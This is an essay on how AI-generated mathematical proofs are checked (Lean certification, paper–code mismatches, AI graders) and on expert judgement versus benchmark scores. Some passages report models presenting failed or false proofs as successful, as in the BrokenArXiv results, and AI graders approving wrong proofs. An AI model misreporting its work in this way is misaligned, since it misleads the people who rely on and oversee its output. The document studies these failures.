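OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes them and the reaction at a meeting of mathematicians in London three days later. In one, OpenAI claims to have proved the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture comes from the question of how little area an infinitely thin needle can sweep out as it rotates, and mathematicians already knew that it holds in up to three dimensions. In another, OpenAI claims to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Computer scientists had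 long assumed the hypothesis was true.

OpenAI published the model's output for both results so experts could start checking them. By early November nobody had reported a completed check, so both results remain unconfirmed.

The remaining result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underpins physicists' understanding of the universe. The prize problem is to prove that the theory exists in a mathematically exact sense and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists. The company has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who say they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before they release it.

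OpenAI did the reverse in early October, when it published first and corrected afterwards. Checking first could save other specialists from wasting time on a faulty proof. But if five people divide 1,147 pages between them, each reads about 230 and no page has a second reader. Mathematicians at the London meeting complained that secrecy makes needless errors more likely and risks creating an illusion of progress. Nobody outside the committee can yet give an informed opinion on the proof.

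### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts had claimed that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which would already have been a major advance. Six weeks later, Alpöge posted a note saying he believed he had found a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude.

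Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, observes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Alpöge's claim was different because he was a serious number theorist and had released the proof as Lean code. He did not publish a readable version. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* reports that an early draft ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he did not want to publish an unreadable mass of AI text. At 100 pages a day, that draft would take almost seven years to read.

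Specialists therefore formed their opinions without reading the proof. Maynard told The New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" it was right, as Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports. Sutherland ran the code on his own computer and had seen at least three other mathematicians do the same, according to Eisenstadt and Metz in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. Anyone can repeat this check, so Alpöge's job at the company that makes Claude can't influence it, nor can the fact that the company had gone public the day before.

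The day after the announcement, the people who maintain Lean and its library Mathlib certified the result. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. The statement is right. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted.
2. The code compiles, which means that Lean processes all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported this and obtained the same proof file.
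3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it, including some by other groups in different programming languages.

The last check addresses the possibility that Lean itself has a fault. Lean checks each logical step with a small program called the kernel, and it has had a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that independently written versions of the kernel are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the checkers also have a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. They worked on an exported file, so malicious code in the original could not interfere with them. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解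 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that, according to Sutherland's record, the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms and so rest on no additional unproved assumptions.

How often checkers accept wrong proofs matters a great deal for a famous problem. Suppose that only one claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a thousand is right. If a referee accepts every right proof and 10% of wrong ones, an accepted proof has about a 1% chance of being right. If a set of checkers also accepts every right proof but only one in a million wrong ones, the chance is 99.9%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how Maynard could be almost certain about an argument he had not read.

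The certified result also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, though not all broader versions of the hypothesis. It implies that the statement of OpenAI's October result about 7/8 is true, but does not show that OpenAI's proof is correct.

The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but this does not indicate doubt about the code. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the prize rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, wait at least two years and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. A 17-million-line program with a four-page note does not yet meet the publication requirement.

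### Whether Lean has the right statement

Checking Alpöge's result took only a day largely because Mathlib already contained the statement, which is not the case for many other results. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, set out what people should ask before they trust AI-generated Lean code. The four checks above follow that post.

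His example is a two-line Lean version of Fermat's last theorem, the theorem that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This mistake would soon be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code covered only the case where *a* and *b* are equal, a short proof would exist and Lean would accept it.

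Someone who knows Lean can read a two-line statement, but statements are often much longer. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, took more than 10,000 lines of definitions because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary concepts. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in its statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

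He considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that those definitions are right. This is reasonable up to a point, because a wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But it uses the proof to support the statement, and a reader would normally want to be sure of the statement first.

In the October manuscripts, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, which Buzzard calls an impressive result in itself. Someone who sees that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

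He had no reason to think that the other files would fail his tests, but nobody had yet run them on many of those files. A certificate of this kind therefore still depends on human work. Experts vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof, so they had no stake in whether a particular proof succeeded.

### A paper and its code that do not match

A correct statement and a valid Lean proof do not guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this with a school-level theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, it produced a valid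 proof by using the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).

The theorem and its Lean proof were correct, but the written proof was wrong. Having to produce code that Lean accepts pushes a model to repair or replace a faulty argument. If someone then presents the code as a verification of the original text, readers will trust an argument that nobody has checked.

Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In the paper, controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of one function is enough to control the first *m* derivatives of another. The Lean code requires *m* + 5, so it proves a weaker result. The paper also bounds the size of an integral in terms of one variable, while the Lean code uses a different argument to prove a different bound, which depends on two variables.

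The weaker estimate was evidently strong enough for the Lean proof, since Lean accepted the final theorem. The stronger estimate in the paper may also be correct. Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that the paper needs the same peer review as any other because the code does not check the paper's intermediate steps. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

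This reply is plausible, but the differences it acknowledges between the paper and the Lean code matter to readers. A mathematician who wants to learn how the proof works will study the paper, not the code. If the paper has a gap where the two differ, Lean's check of the code will not reveal it, and the reader may spend weeks trying to understand a step that is wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can solve the halting problem for every program. No method can therefore resolve the ambiguities in every case, but a person or a model may still be able to compare one paper with one Lean file. Bastounis and colleagues did this for parts of the Navier–Stokes proof, though they call the work delicate and very time-consuming.

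In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, a guest post on Buzzard's blog, seven Lean specialists (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) support translating large parts of mathematics into Lean but object to doing it as quickly as possible. They think a careful, coordinated effort could greatly expand what mathematicians can explore, while a careless one would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

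### AI graders as a substitute

When there is no Lean proof, an AI grader is much faster than a specialist. But it can replace the specialist only if its verdicts agree with those of competent people, especially on wrong proofs that look right.

*QEDBENCH* compared the marks that specialists and AI graders gave to university-level proofs. On average, several leading models gave higher marks than the specialists. If a grader raised every mark by the same amount, users could subtract that amount. Extra marks do more harm if they go mainly to wrong proofs, because people need the grader to catch those proofs.

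This happened on a small scale in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad entry from the team behind Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models. Model judges had approved two proofs that the official graders gave only one point out of seven each. A team can therefore have its own graders' approval and still submit solutions that earn almost no credit, though two proofs are too few to establish how often model judges make such mistakes.

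The risk grows when a harness writes many drafts and submits one that an AI grader accepts. For example, if a system writes 50 drafts for a problem it cannot solve, and the grader has an independent 5% chance of accepting each wrong draft, the chance that the system submits a wrong proof is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. More attempts help with problems the system can solve, but they also give the grader more chances to accept a wrong draft.

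Better checking procedures have helped only somewhat so far. In the Ramanujan Challenge of October 2026, a checking procedure raised agreement with human graders from 54.2% to 63.3%. This removed about a fifth of the disagreements, but more than a third of the verdicts still differed from the human ones. How bad that is depends on the marking scale. If the only marks are pass and fail, tossing a coin would produce 50% agreement, but on a scale with many marks, two careful people may also disagree quite often.

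Agreement on a grade also doesn't show that the grader found the fault. An AI grader that rejected GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to First Proof's problem 5 for being too short, rather than for its misquoted theorem, would agree with the referees for the wrong reason. Because First Proof publishes its referees' reports, researchers can run a harder test of whether a model finds the specific errors that the referees found. The test must also include correct proofs, because otherwise a model that marks every line as wrong would get full marks. It also becomes less reliable once models have trained on the published reports.

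AI graders are more useful for finding passages to check than for giving a final verdict. Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra about the two doubtful passages in the Navier–Stokes paper, and each time it identified the lines that differed between the paper and the code in about three minutes. Their questions specified the passage and the suspected mistranslation, so the results don't show whether Astra would find the problem unprompted. The answers were still useful because a person could check them by comparing the lines.

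### Judges or a bottleneck

One reading of the autumn's events is that specialists still do the most important part of the work. Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents to write a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem in eleven days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to produce such a proof, compiled the code himself on a machine Anthropic lent him, and still said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true. He presumably wanted the project to produce something people could learn from and build on, which 13 million lines do not provide.

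Specialists also have to judge how much a result matters. One of the October manuscripts claims a faster method for multiplying large tables of numbers, an operation that accounts for most of the world's computing. The time such a method needs grows as a power of the table's size, and the paper lowers the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared this to a famous long-jump record that beat the previous one by an enormous margin. But the improvement applies to extremely large tables, and nobody had found a case where the method is faster in practice. Lean could confirm the exponent, but a specialist would have to explain why the result is astonishing even though it gives no reason to rewrite existing software.

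The other reading is that specialists are now the bottleneck. The economist Joshua Gans, whom thezvi quotes, argues that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures or at final verification, the tasks at the beginning and end of research. He expects that showing this will take more time, but probably not much. If he is right, the hundreds of unread manuscripts are an early sign that human checking is too slow to remain the normal way of accepting results.

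The Riemann hypothesis supports this view, at least on the question of whether a theorem is true. Once the statement was in Mathlib, checking the proof took a day and didn't require anyone to understand the argument. Anyone who thinks judges must match the systems they judge would have expected the opposite. Vetting the definition was slower, but it didn't have to wait for the proof. Specialists therefore need not delay the verdict on theorems that Mathlib can already state, though they still would for the Hodge conjecture, with its 10,000 lines of definitions.

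How much the remaining delay matters depends on what people want from a proof. Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and Alpöge's result confirms them all, even if nobody ever follows his argument. But Pasten told Scientific American that the proof could also complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics that so far have only partial connections, "something like a Rosetta Stone", as IBTimes Australia quotes him. He said that people must understand the proof for this to happen, and a proof checker cannot provide that understanding. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a first draft of an explanation by 22 November, and Sutherland expected understanding the proof to take years.

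## Expert judgement compared with benchmark scores

In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 78% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of a test written for specialists, while PhD-level scholars had scored just under 70%, according to the Nature excerpt on Human Progress. o1 also scored 83% on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the United States Mathematical Olympiad. The same month, the mathematician Terence Tao compared the model to a mediocre graduate student.

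### How both verdicts on o1 can be right

The headline scores show o1 under favourable conditions, because OpenAI took 64 answers to each question and counted the most common one. This works for short answers, since many of the 64 will be identical, but hardly ever for long proofs. With a single answer per question, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on the AIME. OpenAI also released only o1-preview at first, which scored 45% on the AIME with single answers. If Tao was using that version, the advertised AIME score was almost twice what his model achieved in one attempt.

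o1's GPQA scores differed widely between subjects. With one answer per question, it scored 93% in physics, 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry. A physicist and a chemist testing it in their own fields could have formed quite different opinions, both consistent with the overall score.

But the discrepancy arises mainly because the tasks differ. A GPQA question contains everything needed to answer it, and its author knows which option is right. An AIME answer is always a whole number from 0 to 999. Tao's complex analysis problem required a long argument with several ideas, and an error anywhere could spoil the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will answer 95% of one-step questions correctly but complete only about 36% of twenty-step arguments without a mistake (0.95²⁰). A supervisor can help the model fix many of the failed arguments by pointing out the errors, as Tao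 did, but will remember how often that was necessary.

Tao's other tasks support this explanation. The question about Cramér's theorem required o1 to recognise a known result from a vague description, which is fairly close to what GPQA tests, and o1 did so without trouble.

### When experts were harsher than the scores

The AIME allows a more direct comparison because it leads to the US Olympiad, where contestants write full proofs. o1's AIME score would have qualified a student for the olympiad. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on the six problems from the 2025 olympiad, starting within hours of their publication. o1-pro, a stronger version of o1 that uses more computing, averaged 1.2 points out of 42, or about 3%.

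Each model attempted every problem four times. All four judges had been on their country's International Mathematical Olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection. They practised on three problems from 2024, and two judges then graded each solution independently, giving up to seven points per problem. The best of the eleven models, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, or 30%. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%.

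The judges also recorded where each proof first went wrong. The most common cause was faulty logic, such as an unjustified step. o3-mini tended to call essential steps "trivial". QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfied the conditions of one problem, but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this error to training that rewards a short boxed answer. If they are right, training models for final-answer tests made this proof worse.

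The grading was not fully blind. After the first round, Petrov and colleagues added five models, including the four that scored highest, and the judges could partly tell which they were. This might have affected some marks, but it is unlikely to explain a difference between 1 point and 12.

Strict human grading only partly explains low proof scores. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou had a program check proofs in a very simple logical language, o4-mini ranked in the bottom half of 24 models, although it had scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME. Similarly, *MathArena* (2025) reports that the best models outperform the top 1% of human participants in the competitions it covers but score below 40% on the proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

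IMO-ProofBench, published in November 2025, also lets readers compare old and new problems. Its advanced part has the six US Olympiad problems from 2025, six altered problems from the 2024 International Olympiad, and 18 new problems by former olympiad medallists. Luong and colleagues had experts grade the proofs, and separately tested most of the same models on 400 short-answer problems.

| Model | Short answers | Proofs: US Olympiad 2025 | Proofs: altered 2024 problems | Proofs: new problems |
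|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 61.1% | 52.4% | 4.8% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 19.0% | 33.3% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 23.8% | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| Grok 4 (heavy) | no result | 76.2% | 7.1% | 11.1% |
| Gemini Deep Think (olympiad version) | 80.0% | 69.0% | 76.2% | 61.1% |

Grok 4 (heavy), a model from xAI, earned 32 of 42 points on the US Olympiad but only about 14 of 126 on the new problems. Contamination is a likely explanation, because solutions to the olympiad had been on public forums for months when Luong and colleagues ran the model in July. The new problems may also have been harder, although Gemini Deep Think did only slightly worse on them than on the olympiad. But Google developed both Gemini and the benchmark, and used the benchmark while improving the model, so that comparison is not neutral. The olympiad also has only six problems, so one more correct proof raises the score by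 17 percentage points.

Expert grades can also differ considerably. On the same six problems, o3 earned 22% of the points from Petrov and colleagues' judges and 52% from Luong and colleagues' judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 25% and 33%, respectively. Petrov and colleagues averaged four attempts, and the two studies used different prompts, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the judges.

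Models have since become much better at olympiad proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 US Olympiad, compared with 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three AI graders marked the solutions and people then reviewed them, but the reviewers relied on the AI graders to find errors in long geometry calculations. The news site AIgazine reports that human graders gave Google's Aletheia 91.9% on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench.

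In 2025 the judges also noticed that the models almost always presented their attempts as successful, whereas a person who can't solve an olympiad problem usually knows it. This fault lasted longer than others. Researchers at the same institutes, ETH Zurich and INSAIT in Sofia, later built a benchmark called BrokenArXiv to test for it. They take a result from a recent paper, change it so that it becomes false, and ask the model to prove it. The model passes if its response disputes the statement or acknowledges that it found no proof. GPT-5.5 scored 72% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could earn three quarters of the points on an olympiad, scored 16% because it offered "proofs" of most of the false statements.

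### When the scores were too harsh

Some physicists reported that frontier models were very capable in the physicists' own work, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on CritPt, a set of research-style physics problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) investigated this discrepancy. Faculty members and graduate researchers each checked questions in their own subfield, drawn from six benchmarks, and decided whether the model, the grading program or the benchmark was at fault. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's scores before and after the corrections.

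| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The experts classified 308 errors and attributed 194 to the benchmarks, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. In one PHYBench problem, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), where *P* is the weight of a ball. The answer key had the equivalent expression √6*P*/18, but the grading program gave no credit. A CritPt problem asked for an energy but did not specify which of two common conventions to use, and their results differ by a factor of four.

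Some of the corrected scores are probably too high. For four of the benchmarks, the experts examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, so they could not find wrong answers that had been marked correct. On HLE-Physics, which comes from a broad test called Humanity's Last Exam, they removed 86 questions. If the model had scored zero on all of them, removing them would by itself raise its score from 47% to about 82%. The new score therefore depends on the experts being right that those questions were faulty. Ansari and colleagues reply that the removed questions were not simply the model's failures, because it often gave a correct solution to a question with a wrong answer key.

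CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, provides cleaner evidence. The experts reviewed all 50 questions regardless of the model's answers, repaired 29 and removed one. The same grader assessed the answers before and after, so the 26-point increase comes mainly from the repairs. CritPt is harder to interpret because its official answers were unavailable and the experts derived their own. Before any repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% against the experts' answers on 56 questions, compared with the published 32%. Most of this difference must come from how the answers were produced and graded, and some may come from disagreement between two groups of physicists.

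Errors can also change how models rank. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol was last of the three main models before the corrections and first afterwards. However, its lead is less than one percentage point, and the experts had chosen the questions from those it had answered incorrectly. These results do not show that the models can replace a physicist. Ansari and colleagues also gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

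FrontierMath had a similar flaw before Epoch AI's correction, which addressed errors in 42% of its problems. Epoch AI repaired or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4. If all 19 faults had caused correct answers to count as wrong, a mathematician who made no mistakes would have scored 62% on the old version of that tier. Some of the faults may have been harmless, but the earlier record of 48% still overstated how many of these research problems models failed.

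SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, had the same problem even though experts had already checked it. Ansari and colleagues mention it as an attempt to improve an older benchmark by expert selection. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that models often failed. The Decoder reports that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. A programmer whose correct solutions failed all those tests would score at most 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, so a higher score could partly be due to memory. It concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability.

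Such errors become more important as models improve. Suppose a share *e* of the questions is faulty and always marked wrong, and a model solves a share *p* of the sound ones. The proportion of its failures that are really the benchmark's fault is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *p*)).

If 5% of a benchmark's questions are faulty and models are marked wrong on all of them, these questions account for about 10% of the errors of a model that solves half of the sound questions. For a model that solves 99% of the sound questions, they account for 84%. A score that stops rising at 95% may therefore reflect faulty questions rather than the limit of the model's ability. Benchmarks built only from problems that models fail have the same difficulty from the start. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a test called Apex, for which half of 24 such problems had to be dropped after closer checking.

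A benchmark score depends on expert judgement as much as Tao's remark does, but the experts made their judgements earlier, when they wrote the questions and answers. A mistake in an answer key affects every model tested with it, while one assessor's mistake affects only one report. An assessor who reads the output can also recognise that an unexpected answer is good, as Tamara Kolda did in First Proof's first batch.

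### Strengths and weaknesses of each method

The table compares individual reports with blind refereeing, surveys and benchmarks that score only the final answer. The entries describe typical cases, and a careful individual report can be better than a careless benchmark.

| | Individual report | Blind refereeing | Survey | Final-answer benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Low | Moderate | Low | High with the same set-up |
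| Number of tasks | A few | About ten | Unknown | Dozens to hundreds |
| Cost | Hours of one specialist's time | Days of work by dozens of specialists | Minutes per respondent | High to build, low to run |
| Exposure to contamination | Depends on the tasks | Low with unpublished problems | Low for current work | High if public, lower if private |
| Comparability over time | Low | Limited | Moderate if the question stays the same | High until the questions change |
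| Resistance to saturation | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Ability to notice unexpected faults | High | High | Limited | Very low |

An individual report is hard to repeat because the result depends on a conversation that may go differently the next time. Panel members use written rules but still disagree. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two people mark 48 solutions to the 2025 US Olympiad problems on the seven-point scale. The two markers gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. The solutions contained deliberately inserted errors, which makes agreement harder than on proofs that are clearly right or worthless. Survey answers can change in a follow-up interview, as some did at Anthropic.

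Benchmarks are the easiest assessments to repeat, but small changes to the set-up can change scores a great deal. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that DeepSeek-v3.2's score on a set of programming problems rose from 25% to 50% when the testers raised the limit on tool calls from 20 to 200. Gemini 3 Flash did worse when the prompt included the instruction "think step by step".

With more tasks, evaluators can detect smaller differences between models. Tao described four tasks and First Proof uses ten problems, while GPQA Diamond has 198 questions and FrontierMath has 338. *Beyond Benchmarks* uses its proof competitions, of six to twelve problems each, to track general progress but not to rank models. Survey respondents may have used a model for hundreds of tasks, but nobody has a list of them.

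The methods differ in when their costs arise. Individual reports and surveys need little preparation, whereas First Proof has to recruit a new panel for each batch. Specialists have to write and check a benchmark's questions, but running it is cheap by comparison. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $1.26 per problem on the tests in *Beyond Benchmarks*.

An individual assessor can avoid contamination by choosing unpublished problems, as First Proof does, but may also pick a problem whose solution is already online. People who answer a survey about their daily work are mostly thinking of new tasks, which a model is less likely to have seen in training. Public benchmark questions are the most exposed to contamination, and a developer that funded a benchmark may be able to see even its private questions.

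Comparing results over time requires the same tasks and the same standard. Tao changed both between 2024 and 2026, and First Proof uses new problems for every batch. A survey can repeat its question, but Anthropic changed the wording of its own between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Benchmarks are best suited to such comparisons because anyone can give an old test to a new model, although scores from before and after a correction to the test are not comparable.

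Individual assessors and panels can switch to harder problems, but a panel's batch of ten may soon be too easy, since ProofCouncil already solved nine in October. Survey questions can instead set too high a bar. Both times Anthropic asked whether a model could replace a junior researcher, everyone ended up answering no, so the surveys could not show whether the newer model had come any closer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish benchmarks on which only the top two or three models score about 95% from those on which most models score above 90%. The first kind is still useful for comparing weaker models, which matters to someone choosing a cheap one.

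Unexpected faults are hard to find without reading the output, as individual assessors and First Proof's referees do. A survey will uncover them only if it has a space for comments. A final-answer benchmark records that an answer is wrong, but not why. The physicists who read GPT-5.6 Sol's failures found a problem on which it had correctly obtained the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. Judged by its score alone, the model would have seemed not to know the physics.

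### Choosing a method and reporting the result

Benchmarks are best for comparing several models, or versions of one model, on the same kind of task. They are most useful when scores are well away from 0% and 100%. Specialists should read a sample of the remaining failures, along with some of the answers marked right, before anyone interprets those failures as a limit of the models. Blind refereeing is worth the effort when an important decision or claim, such as the claim that a system can prove new theorems, depends on long pieces of work. Surveys can show how widely users' opinions of a model differ, but they should not replace measurements of speed or ability.

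Individual reports are most useful for finding out what to test next. Reports that models claimed to have solved every problem led to BrokenArXiv, and physicists' good experiences led to the re-grading. When an expert's opinion conflicts with a score, that is a reason to investigate both. If the expert thinks less of the model than its score suggests, the benchmark may reward guessing or contain problems from the training data. If the expert thinks more of it, the answer key may be wrong, or the expert may have helped the model without noticing.

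Others can investigate only if the report contains enough information. An assessor can provide most of it in a few lines:

1. The tasks, how many there were and how the assessor chose them, and whether a solution was already published. Ideally the assessor makes the list before trying the model.
2. The exact model version, the harness and tools, and the prompts, preferably with links to the full conversations.
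3. All the help the model received, including hints, corrections, repeated attempts and the choice of the best answer.
4. The failures as well as the successes, how the assessor checked the answers, and which ones remain unchecked.
5. Any payment, free access, employment or other interest in the result, including a wish to see the model fail.

For example, a mathematician might report trying a named model on eight unproved lemmas from a current paper, with two attempts at each and one hint on the fifth. The model proved three, gave wrong proofs of four and declined to attempt the remaining one. Checking took six hours, and the developer had provided free access. A reader could then see that the model succeeded on three of the eight lemmas, that one of those successes might have depended on the hint, and that all the lemmas came from a single field. If the mathematician also compared the model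 to a graduate student, the reader would know what kind of help the model had needed.
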